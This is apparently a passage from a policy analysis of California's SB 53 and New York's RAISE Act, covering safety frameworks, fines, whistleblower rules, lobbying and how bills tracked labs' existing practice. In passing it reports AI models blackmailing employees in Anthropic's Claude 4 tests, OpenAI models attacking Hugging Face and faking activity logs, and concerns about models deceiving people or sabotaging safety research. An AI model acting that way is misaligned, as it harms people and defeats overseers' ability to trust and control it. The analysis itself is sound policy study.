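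SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this narrow eligibility to late amendments. SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law to report violations of the act, so "illusion" is too strong. A product engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised test can rely on the general law, but has much less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Many dangers may fall into this category because companies write their own frameworks.

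SB 53's ban on false statements goes further than Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, which covered only lies about following a framework. The law bans such lies by large developers, and it also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. As worded, the ban could cover an executive's claim in an interview as well as a sentence in a system card. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

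### The company writes the promise

Each large developer decides for itself which tests to run, which results are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. Once it publishes those decisions in its framework, the law requires it to follow them. The attorney general can act against a developer that leaves a required subject out of its framework or breaks a promise in it, but cannot reject a framework because its promises are too weak.

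The bill deliberately prescribed no particular standards for what companies disclosed, a point the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysis noted shortly before the final votes. After Newsom signed it, the Carnegie Endowment described the requirements as ones companies could fill in as they worked out best practices. The legislature's findings acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

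*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi (2026) and a dozen others, gives the best case for this design. It argues that companies have much of the relevant expertise, and that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could entrench bad practices. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them produce evidence that legislators can use later. The case comes from people close to the policy. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state's emergency office. Even they say California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be.

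Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This understates the law, since developers must also act on those intentions and summarize their test results. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is more specific and harder to answer. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local.

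A company can also weaken the promises in its framework, as several companies have done with their voluntary frameworks. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", which is consistent with letting a company abandon a commitment if it discloses the change.

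SB 53's requirements don't automatically become stricter as developers' safety practices improve. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. The review doesn't cover what a developer's safety framework must contain. Anthropic had wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Cities and counties can't set stricter rules either, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

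### Which of Anthropic's documents is binding?

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it will comply with SB 53. It was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework is separate from Anthropic's RSP, which suggests that SB 53 did not make the RSP itself legally binding.

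Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by ability and describes the company's safeguards, protection of model weights and response to incidents. Anthropic said the framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy setting out what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from what the law requires.

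The compliance framework is therefore the document Anthropic must follow or risk a fine. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP probably doesn't violate that duty. The attorney general might argue that it does, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits that description. Anthropic's clear labeling of the two documents would make that argument harder to win. But falsely claiming to have followed the RSP could still break the law, as a misleading statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

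There are legitimate reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework. A company may set more ambitious goals if it won't be fined for missing them, and it can revise a voluntary policy more freely. Anthropic's changelog shows five new versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. But campaigners who cite the RSP as the practice that became law are citing a document whose promises the state can't directly enforce unless the compliance framework repeats them.

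### What happens if a lab skips a test?

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test every new frontier model before release to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A competitor then launches a stronger model. The developer releases its own model three weeks early, and the outside team never gets access.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. He would have to show that:

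1. the lab is a large frontier developer, by computing power and by the previous year's revenue
2. the framework that applied on the day of release contained the promise, and the promise covered this model
3. the lab released the model without the test

Because this is a civil case, he would ordinarily need to show that each point is more likely true than not. He would not need to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. The penalty clause also does not require him to prove that the lab broke its promise on purpose, although the size of the fine depends on the violation's severity.

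The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the lab's transparency report also falsely claimed that the outside team had tested the model, that would be a second violation, and the total could reach $2 million. The lab could hardly argue that it made the claim in good faith. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so the attorney general might try to charge more, for instance if the lab had skipped the same test for several models.

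These fines are tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of November 2. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every eight minutes, and a hundred such fines would come to about 0.6% of the quarter's revenue. If a company of that size released a model three weeks early and its sales over those weeks rose by only 0.03%, the extra revenue would exceed a maximum fine. Any real deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as the embarrassment of a public lawsuit or what investigators might find.

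The lab could also have avoided a violation by removing the promise from its framework before the release. It would then have had to publish only the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't settle what would happen if the lab changed the text internally, released the model the next day and published the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version was still binding.

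The second point may be the hardest to prove, because companies choose the wording. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule this out. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods (Fortune, 2026). A court deciding such a case would have to interpret a text that the defendant wrote and can rewrite before its next release.

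The attorney general can subpoena evidence. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. That sounds like the kind of statement SB 53 forbids, but the laws Bonta cites on the complaint's first page are California's much older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for an injunction as well as penalties, while SB 53's penalty clause provides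 only for fines.

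## Did matching existing practice defeat the claim that the bill was unworkable?

The campaign over SB 53 tested the first claim behind the tactic, that opponents can't credibly call a bill unworkable if leading labs already do what it requires. The claim held up fairly well for the core of the bill. By September 2025, the main trade groups were not arguing that large developers would be unable to publish and follow a safety framework. But they still opposed the bill, and Wiener had to make substantial concessions before Newsom signed it.

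### How supporters used the argument

In July, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener had said that codifying companies' voluntary commitments would create a level playing field. When the Assembly's privacy committee considered the amended bill on September 11, its vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how legislators could know it wouldn't stifle innovation, and whether people with bad intentions would obey it. Wiener answered that only a few labs could train such models and that they had "all committed to take safety steps", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said the bill called for them to be transparent about it. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said SB 53 would be the first legislation to "actually hold them accountable to those promises".

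Wiener and Billen had cited what companies promised, but Anthropic cited what they were already doing. It told legislators that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as labs with similar approaches. Anthropic had tested Claude 4 and found worrying behavior, such as blackmailing employees. Amodei told KQED that other large companies could do this kind of testing too, since Anthropic had managed it while being profitable and growing fast.

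Existing practice is better evidence than a promise that a requirement is workable, because a company can promise something it later finds it can't do. But Amodei's example covered only testing and disclosure. It didn't show that a company could report an incident within 15 days or regularly brief the state about its internal models, duties that companies had much less experience with.

Anthropic also repeated its July argument that without a law, labs might cut back on safety and disclosure. This is slightly at odds with the claim that the duties were easy, since companies gain almost nothing by dropping a practice that takes almost no effort. Both arguments can hold if the practice is easy today but becomes expensive later, for instance when a bad test result would delay a valuable release.

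### What opponents said

Five groups had registered outright opposition by September, including the Consumer Technology Association, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four others opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Three of those four, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, set out their reasons in a joint letter, which the California Legislature's committee staff printed at length. The Chamber of Progress told the committee that it agreed with the other associations. The joint letter made these complaints:

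- The bill should cover dangerous models whoever makes them. Its revenue threshold spared small developers, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a powerful model.
- Developers should not be responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it.
- Quarterly summaries about internal models were unnecessary, and criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state.
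- California already had strong whistleblower laws, and people doing research could reasonably disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger".
- A company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. A $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error, and companies should get at least 60 days to correct a violation.

None of these objections amounts to a claim that a large developer can't write a framework, follow it, or publish a report on a new model. The complaint about the 15 days comes closest, but the bill already let a developer amend its report when it learned more.

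The practical complaints are also mostly about duties that labs were not already performing, such as the reports on internal models and the deadline for reporting incidents. This is probably the best evidence for the tactic in the SB 53 record. It isn't conclusive, because the groups also thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail he required in frameworks and reports, and they may have been content with those duties only because he had already softened them.

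The bill's design, as well as labs' past conduct, made its core duties hard to call impossible. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in July that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols", would publish them and would then have to follow them. A company can hardly complain that it is unable to follow a protocol it wrote itself, and this would be true even if no lab had ever published one.

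The objections differed from those to SB 1047 a year earlier:

| Objection | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| It can't be done | Developers can't recall downloaded copies of open models; regulators don't know enough about testing | Companies may not have all the facts about an incident within 15 days |
| It costs too much | Costs could reach startups; developers could be liable for what others do with their models | Large fines for small errors, frequent reports, risks to trade secrets |
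| It belongs to Congress | OpenAI and others | OpenAI |
| It conflicts with rules elsewhere | Mostly part of the case for leaving the matter to Congress | OpenAI warned of a patchwork of state rules and of duplicating European ones |
| It covers the wrong developers | Newsom said smaller models could be as dangerous | Trade groups said the same of smaller companies |

Claims that compliance was impossible weakened the most. Critics of SB 1047 had a valid technical objection to applying its shutdown duty to open models, but SB 53 had no such duty. The objections about Congress and about which companies to cover survived because labs' existing practices have no bearing on them. Even if every lab already published a framework, it could still be better for Congress to require one. Wiener again answered that Congress was unlikely to act, noting that it had never passed even a basic data privacy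 law.

The comparison can't show whether opponents changed their arguments because labs already did these things or because SB 53 required less. The two are hard to separate, since basing a bill on existing practice is one way to limit what it requires.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On August 11, 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom about California's plans. OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter on its website by saying that the country had to choose between clear national standards and a patchwork of state rules that could "slow innovation without improving safety". It counted about 1,000 bills in state legislatures and suggested that the United States would have struggled to win the Space Race if each state had regulated transistors.

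In the letter, OpenAI (2025) also asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which it said "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" (quoted in PYMNTS).

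Wiener argued that a law would be a light burden because companies had already made these commitments. OpenAI used similar reasoning against a separate state law, which it said would largely duplicate similar requirements it was already accepting elsewhere. Any bill based on existing practice is open to this objection, which becomes more plausible the more closely the bill follows that practice.

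OpenAI's request had a serious flaw, though, because a company can sign a code and then break it. If signing were enough, California would have to treat that company as compliant and leave enforcement to Brussels, or to a federal agency whose agreement with the company might be voluntary. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose a more convenient regulator. That may be too harsh, because duplicate paperwork is a real burden, and a company that had actually met stricter rules elsewhere would add little safety by filing everything twice. The enacted law makes a small concession by letting the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule that is at least equivalent to California's, but the office can't accept a signature on the European code instead.

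A year later, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If OpenAI had found SB 53 unworkable, it would hardly have asked the state to extend it. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to look responsible that month, and SB 53 was milder than the bill legislators were considering when Lehane wrote his letter.

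### Why did Newsom sign?

Legislators' votes are weak evidence that matching existing practice defeated the claim, because both houses had also passed SB 1047. The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but that was before July, while the bill still dealt only with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. Bauer-Kahan's committee approved the final version by 12 votes to 1. Wiener had to win over Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and several things had changed since then.

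First, Newsom now had the advice he had asked for. In his veto message he had agreed that California needed safety protocols and couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules grounded in evidence. Wiener could now tell him that SB 53 carried out his own working group's recommendations. This was probably useful to Newsom mainly as political cover, because the bill matched the recommendations only loosely. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size and had recommended independent evaluation, while Wiener's September amendments raised the revenue threshold and removed an audit requirement. The trade groups quoted the working group's report against the bill on the size threshold and the disclosure of sensitive information.

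SB 53 also carried much smaller penalties than SB 1047. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. It also has no shutdown duty or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The largest companies therefore had far less reason to use their influence to seek a veto.

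The revenue threshold is a weaker explanation for why Newsom treated the two bills differently. It helped Wiener answer the charge that he was burdening startups, but it didn't address Newsom's 2024 objection about dangerous smaller models. Wiener's late amendments did require smaller frontier developers to publish some basic facts, which may have helped a little. The computing cluster was popular, but SB 1047 had included one too, so it can't explain the difference.

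Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, and KQED thought its support might help convince the governor. But there is good reason to doubt that it was decisive, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Anthropic had written to him in cautious support and Amodei says he also phoned him. Google, Meta and OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2025 none of them had registered a position on SB 53 with the committee. When Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had stayed out of it, he said he couldn't speak for them. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, did send a letter asking for amendments, but that puts less pressure on a governor than several of his state's largest companies openly asking him for a veto.

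The simplest explanation for Newsom's signature may be that his office helped shape the text. Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with the administration before making the September amendments, and Billen described those amendments as the result of negotiations with the administration and others. A governor has little reason to veto a bill his own staff have just negotiated. Labs' existing practices probably made that negotiation easier by supplying duties the companies could accept. It is impossible to tell from one signature how much those practices contributed, because the penalties, the experts and the companies' positions had all changed at once.

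### Did the law raise rivals' costs?

A company that already pays for a safety practice benefits if the law makes its competitors pay for it too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A leading lab therefore has a selfish reason to support laws based on its own practices. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a version of this argument in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

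Supporters who talk about a level playing field partly concede that a lab could back the bill out of self-interest. A lab that spends money on safety while its competitors don't will want a common rule whether it cares about the public or only about its market share. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore poor evidence about its motives, and looking at who would pay and how much is more useful.

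The full set of duties applies to only a handful of companies, and most leading developers already published frameworks. If a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold had to hire ten people at $500,000 a year each to comply, they would cost it $5 million a year, or about 1% of its revenue. For Google or Microsoft, the same expense would be trivial.

SB 53 lets each company set its own standards, so a rival can comply with fewer tests and cheaper safeguards than Anthropic's. This makes the law a poor way to hold back competitors. The objection that a lab could use it that way would be much stronger if the law prescribed one lab's particular tests or security controls.

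The objection also doesn't fit well with the trade groups' complaint that SB 53 spared small developers. A law can't do much to keep startups out of the market if it exempts them from most of its duties. Amodei told KQED that he liked the distinction between large and small companies partly because Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

Critics can point out that in July 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, a fifth of the final figure, which could have covered more of its smaller competitors. But Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after Wiener published the version with the higher threshold, so it evidently didn't think covering those companies was essential.

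### Amodei's defense

Other critics thought the law did too little. The day after Newsom signed it, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Committee staff had written that Wiener narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

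In a post of December 7, 2026, Amodei answered an advocate who had questioned whether Anthropic would support the strong rules it favored in public (translated in full by the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had wanted the strongest SB 53 it could get and had earlier produced a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill. Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would be at least neutral.

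Amodei said he had learned from SB 1047 that a bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic did not yet count as large. He spent weeks on the bill, wrote several alternative designs for it and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also read economists' work on regulatory capture at the time, and concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics mostly misapply the idea to AI regulation. He didn't explain in the post how he reached that conclusion.

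Amodei's account of the compromise on SB 53 fits the other evidence. OpenAI had lobbied Newsom in August, and by the September hearing the large platforms were taking no position. Politico's headline on the amendments, in a story KQED linked to, included the phrase "apparent input from OpenAI, others". The stronger draft he mentioned is harder to assess because he didn't identify it. If he meant the proposal Anthropic published in July 2025, it was stronger in that it covered smaller companies, but weaker in other ways, such as not requiring companies to report incidents.

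If Amodei is right, the tactic's first claim needs a large qualification. Wiener could show that leading labs already did most of what his bill required, but he still had to make concessions to get a large company to stay neutral. Companies could threaten to oppose the bill even without a convincing argument that it was unworkable.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had always called SB 53 a start, and the company had indeed asked for additions when it endorsed the bill. He says the law made it possible for Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in passing Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country. Those efforts came after SB 53, but by then legislators in other states had their own reasons to act, including that models had become much more capable over the previous year.

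## Were proposals dropped when no lab was already doing them?

If anchoring is real, legislators amending a bill should keep clauses that match what leading labs already do and drop those that go further. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are good test cases because legislators amended both heavily in 2025. The prediction fits what happened to the audit clauses well, but it fits several other clauses rather poorly.

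### SB 53 from July to September

The first changes made SB 53 stricter. On July 16, 2025, a week after Wiener added the duties on frontier developers, the Assembly's privacy committee approved amendments that included a yearly third-party audit. According to the California Legislature's analysis, starting in 2030 each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to report whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to tell. Such an auditor might have caught the kind of wording that OpenAI called ambiguous in its 2026 dispute with the Midas Project, but the audits would not have started until four years after that dispute.

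Committee staff chose 2030 to give the market for AI auditors time to grow. They also argued that New York's legislature had just passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but they were citing an old version of the bill. Legislators had removed the requirement before passing the bill.

In 2025 some developers had outsiders test their models before release, but a yearly audit of whether a company had followed its own framework was not standard practice. By September 2, the California Legislature's summary of SB 53 no longer listed the audit requirement, as one would expect from anchoring.

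Other clauses changed between the July text and the final one of September 5:

- Developers would have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. No major developer did this at the time, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, pointed out. In the final text they send the state a confidential summary instead.
- Whistleblower protection covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The September 2 summary still mentioned contractors, but the California Legislature's analysis of the final text refers only to "covered employees", the narrower group of staff who work on safety risks.
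- The attorney general could have changed the definition of a large developer by regulation. In the final text, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Developers had to describe their precautions "in specific detail". Now they describe how they "approach" them.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July wording had covered unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control even if it damaged only property, and a model's deception of its developer even without proof that it had increased catastrophic risk. The narrower definition probably mattered a year later, when state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. Under the July wording, California could have argued that the attack damaged Hugging Face's property, or that the models' faked activity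 logs were reportable deception.

A few late changes made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and legislators later added an explicit duty to comply with it. They also simplified the fines. The July amendments allowed fines of up to $10 million, but only for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit for a knowing violation that created no such risk was $100,000. The final maximum for either is $1 million, which is 90% lower for the first kind of violation but ten times higher for the second, which may be more common.

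The softened bill still had opponents, with final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Like Wiener, Bores said his bill built on companies' promises. He told the IAPP, a privacy association that also publishes news, that the bill largely replicated commitments from the Biden White House and the Seoul summit. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," he said.

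The bill still went well beyond SB 53. An early version, published by the New York State Senate, included these duties and penalties:

- A large developer could not deploy a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the company's own use, except for development and testing.
- It had to hire an auditor every year, starting almost as soon as the law took effect, and publish the auditor's report with some redactions.
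- It had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.
- It could not retaliate against employees or contractors who reported serious risks.
- It faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The audit would have been much more demanding than California's. The auditor would have had to check compliance with all the main duties, including the ban on releasing dangerous models, whereas California's auditor would have checked only whether the company followed a document it had written itself.

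New York legislators dropped the audit duty and the whistleblower protections before the bill passed in June 2025. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), already lacks the audit duty, although CSIS writes that the duty disappeared from the signed text, which could suggest that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it away.

That version kept the release ban, the 72-hour deadline and the fines. It also required developers to have appropriate safeguards, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The Senate passed it almost unanimously. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, objected that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products. Opponents were still calling the bill unworkable even though its sponsor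 had based it on companies' promises. Their argument made some sense against the release ban, since a developer would have to predict harm well enough to satisfy a court.

Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate changes. She signed the act in December, on the 19th according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. A follow-up bill then repealed the June text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

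Much of the new text closely follows SB 53. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same ten subjects for a safety framework and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's legislators also adopted California's finding that companies had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. The new text drops the release ban, the safeguards duty, and the requirements for detailed test records and named senior staff.

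The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer broke its framework with four models and a court counted four violations, the June text would have allowed fines of up to $100 million. The replacement allows up to $10 million, and California's law allows up to $4 million.

Copying SB 53 also made the RAISE Act stricter in some ways. The rewrite added duties that were not in the June text, to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about risks from internal use. It lowered the casualty threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50 and added loss of control to the listed risks. It also removed a limit on developers' responsibility for what other people do with their models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the earlier wording required the harm to be a "probable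 consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it.

### The clause-by-clause test

The table compares the main clauses with what labs were doing in 2025.

| Clause | Did leading labs do it? | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Mostly yes | Kept, with less detail | Kept |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes, unevenly | Kept, with less detail | Added in the rewrite |
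| Name someone responsible for compliance | Anthropic did | Not included | Passed in June, then removed |
| Withhold models that are too dangerous | Promised, using their own thresholds | Not included | Passed in June, then removed |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly, through company policies | Kept, for fewer workers | Removed before the June vote |
| Hire a yearly compliance auditor | Not standard practice | Added in July, then removed | Removed before the June vote |
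| Disclose risks from internal use | Not regularly | Public duty became a confidential one | Confidential duty added in the rewrite |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Not regularly | Kept at 15 days, for fewer incidents | Kept at 72 hours, for fewer incidents |
| Pay fines for violations | No | Maximum cut from $10 million to $1 million | Maximum cut from $30 million to $3 million |

The first two rows and the audit fit the prediction. Both states kept the requirements to publish frameworks and system cards, which labs already did, but neither kept yearly audits, which were unusual.

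The release ban is the most awkward case for anchoring, because it was dropped even though it was close to what companies had promised at Seoul. The important difference is that the Seoul commitments let the company judge whether a model is too dangerous, while the June text would have let the attorney general ask a court to do so.

CSIS illustrates why this matters with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company gave only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. No authority could have required this, and another company might have released the model. Even under the new laws, a state can hold a company to a promise to restrict access only if the company has chosen to put that promise in its framework.

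Anchoring also doesn't explain why the requirement to name senior staff was dropped, since Anthropic already had an officer responsible for its RSP and appointing one costs little. CSIS suggests that legislators may have been reluctant to impose personal accountability, and that companies resisted rules about which managers would be responsible.

California kept a narrow version of the whistleblower protection clause, while New York dropped it from the RAISE Act. Labs' practices can't explain the difference, because they were the same whichever state was legislating. CSIS describes these protections as cheap and widely accepted, and calls their removal in New York a missed opportunity.

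New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents survived without any matching lab practice, but the rewrite also narrowed what counts as an incident. The June text covered a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of technical controls, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face could well have met that definition. The final act uses SB 53's shorter list, so New York developers will have fewer incidents to report than under the June text, though they will have to report them sooner than SB 53 requires.

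New York's legislators also went beyond codifying what labs already did, adding duties that neither the labs' practices nor SB 53 contained. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider requiring more disclosure. Large developers must file a statement every two years identifying their main owners and contacts, and must pay for the office's work. A company's framework must describe its precautions "in detail", while California's law requires only a description of the company's approach.

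A different rule fits the table better. Legislators mostly kept duties to give the public or the state information, and dropped duties that would let an outsider judge whether a company was safe enough or had kept its word. This explains why they dropped the audit, the release ban and the safeguards duty, but kept incident reports and summaries about internal models, which labs weren't regularly providing. It doesn't explain why New York dropped whistleblower protections, since those are mainly a way to get information. Another exception is that state attorneys general can still sue a company for breaking its framework.

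### What the CSIS comparison adds

CSIS found that demanding bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. This is broadly right, but it is based on only six state bills. By the study's end in June 2026, only SB 1047 had been defeated. California and New York had each enacted one bill, Illinois had approved one, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending. Most of the evidence that demanding approaches fail therefore comes from clauses that legislators removed, such as SB 1047's shutdown duty, which none of the newer bills contains. Illinois's law is a partial exception to the pattern because it requires outside audits.

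Legislators also did not simply copy Anthropic. Every scheme in the comparison except the proposal Anthropic published in July 2025 included security measures such as protecting model weights, which leading labs, including Anthropic, did in practice.

CSIS thinks SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a text, New York and the sponsors of the Massachusetts bill moved quickly toward it. If so, California's law influenced New York's more than labs' practices did. Labs still had an indirect influence, because California had based much of its law on what they did.

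The RAISE Act is also a rough test of whether a more ambitious first draft produces a stricter law. Bores and Gounardes started with a much tougher bill than Wiener did in 2025 and ended with almost the same law. Starting tougher may be why they got the 72-hour deadline and the higher fines for repeat violations, but they still lost the release ban. This is evidence against the idea that SB 53 ended up modest mainly because Wiener started from labs' practices. The evidence is weak, though, because Hochul could point to California's finished law as an alternative. Without SB 53, she might have accepted more of the June text.

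### Lobbying, governors and preemption

Lobbying explains several of the cuts at least as well as anchoring does. In July 2025, CalChamber and other trade groups sent legislators a long list of objections to SB 53. They objected to the words "in specific detail", which legislators removed. They wanted developers to be able to rely on existing model cards (another name for system cards), which the final law allows. They also warned that too many workers could claim whistleblower protection and that the attorney general had too much power to change the law's scope. Legislators acted on both complaints but refused the groups' requests for a 60-day correction period and for a threshold that didn't depend on a developer's size.

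The level of detail required by law is the best case for distinguishing between the two explanations. Leading labs already published long system cards, and Anthropic wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards. If legislators had been following the best existing practice, they would have kept the detail, but they removed it, as the trade groups had asked.

But lobbying and anchoring are generally hard to separate. Companies have more reason to fight a duty that would force them to do something new, so existing practice partly determines which clauses they lobby against. Anchoring may therefore work mainly through companies' objections, and much less through drafters failing to imagine requirements beyond existing practice. CSIS likewise says release bans were dropped because of industry opposition and worries that they were too prescriptive and burdensome.

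The governors also influenced which proposals were dropped. New York's legislature passed the release ban and the large fines, and both disappeared only after the bill reached Hochul. An online encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, attributes the removal of the ban to her negotiations with the legislature. In California, Wiener made his final amendments after working closely with Newsom's administration. A governor may cut a clause because companies asked for its removal, because it seems badly designed, or because another state has left it out. The successive versions of the bill don't show which of these reasons led Hochul to make the cuts.

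New York may have copied California to avoid federal preemption, since nearly identical laws are harder to attack as a patchwork than very different ones. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer warned that very different state rules could create the patchwork that supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws feared. In December, the month Hochul signed the act, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS.

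The threat of federal preemption explains the earlier changes less well. New York's legislature passed the release ban and the $30 million fines after the US House had voted to ban state AI regulation, so the threat did not stop legislators from voting for a strict bill. California's final cuts came in September, after the US Senate had rejected the House's ban and three months before Trump's order.

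## How good are the practices that became law, and can companies weaken them?

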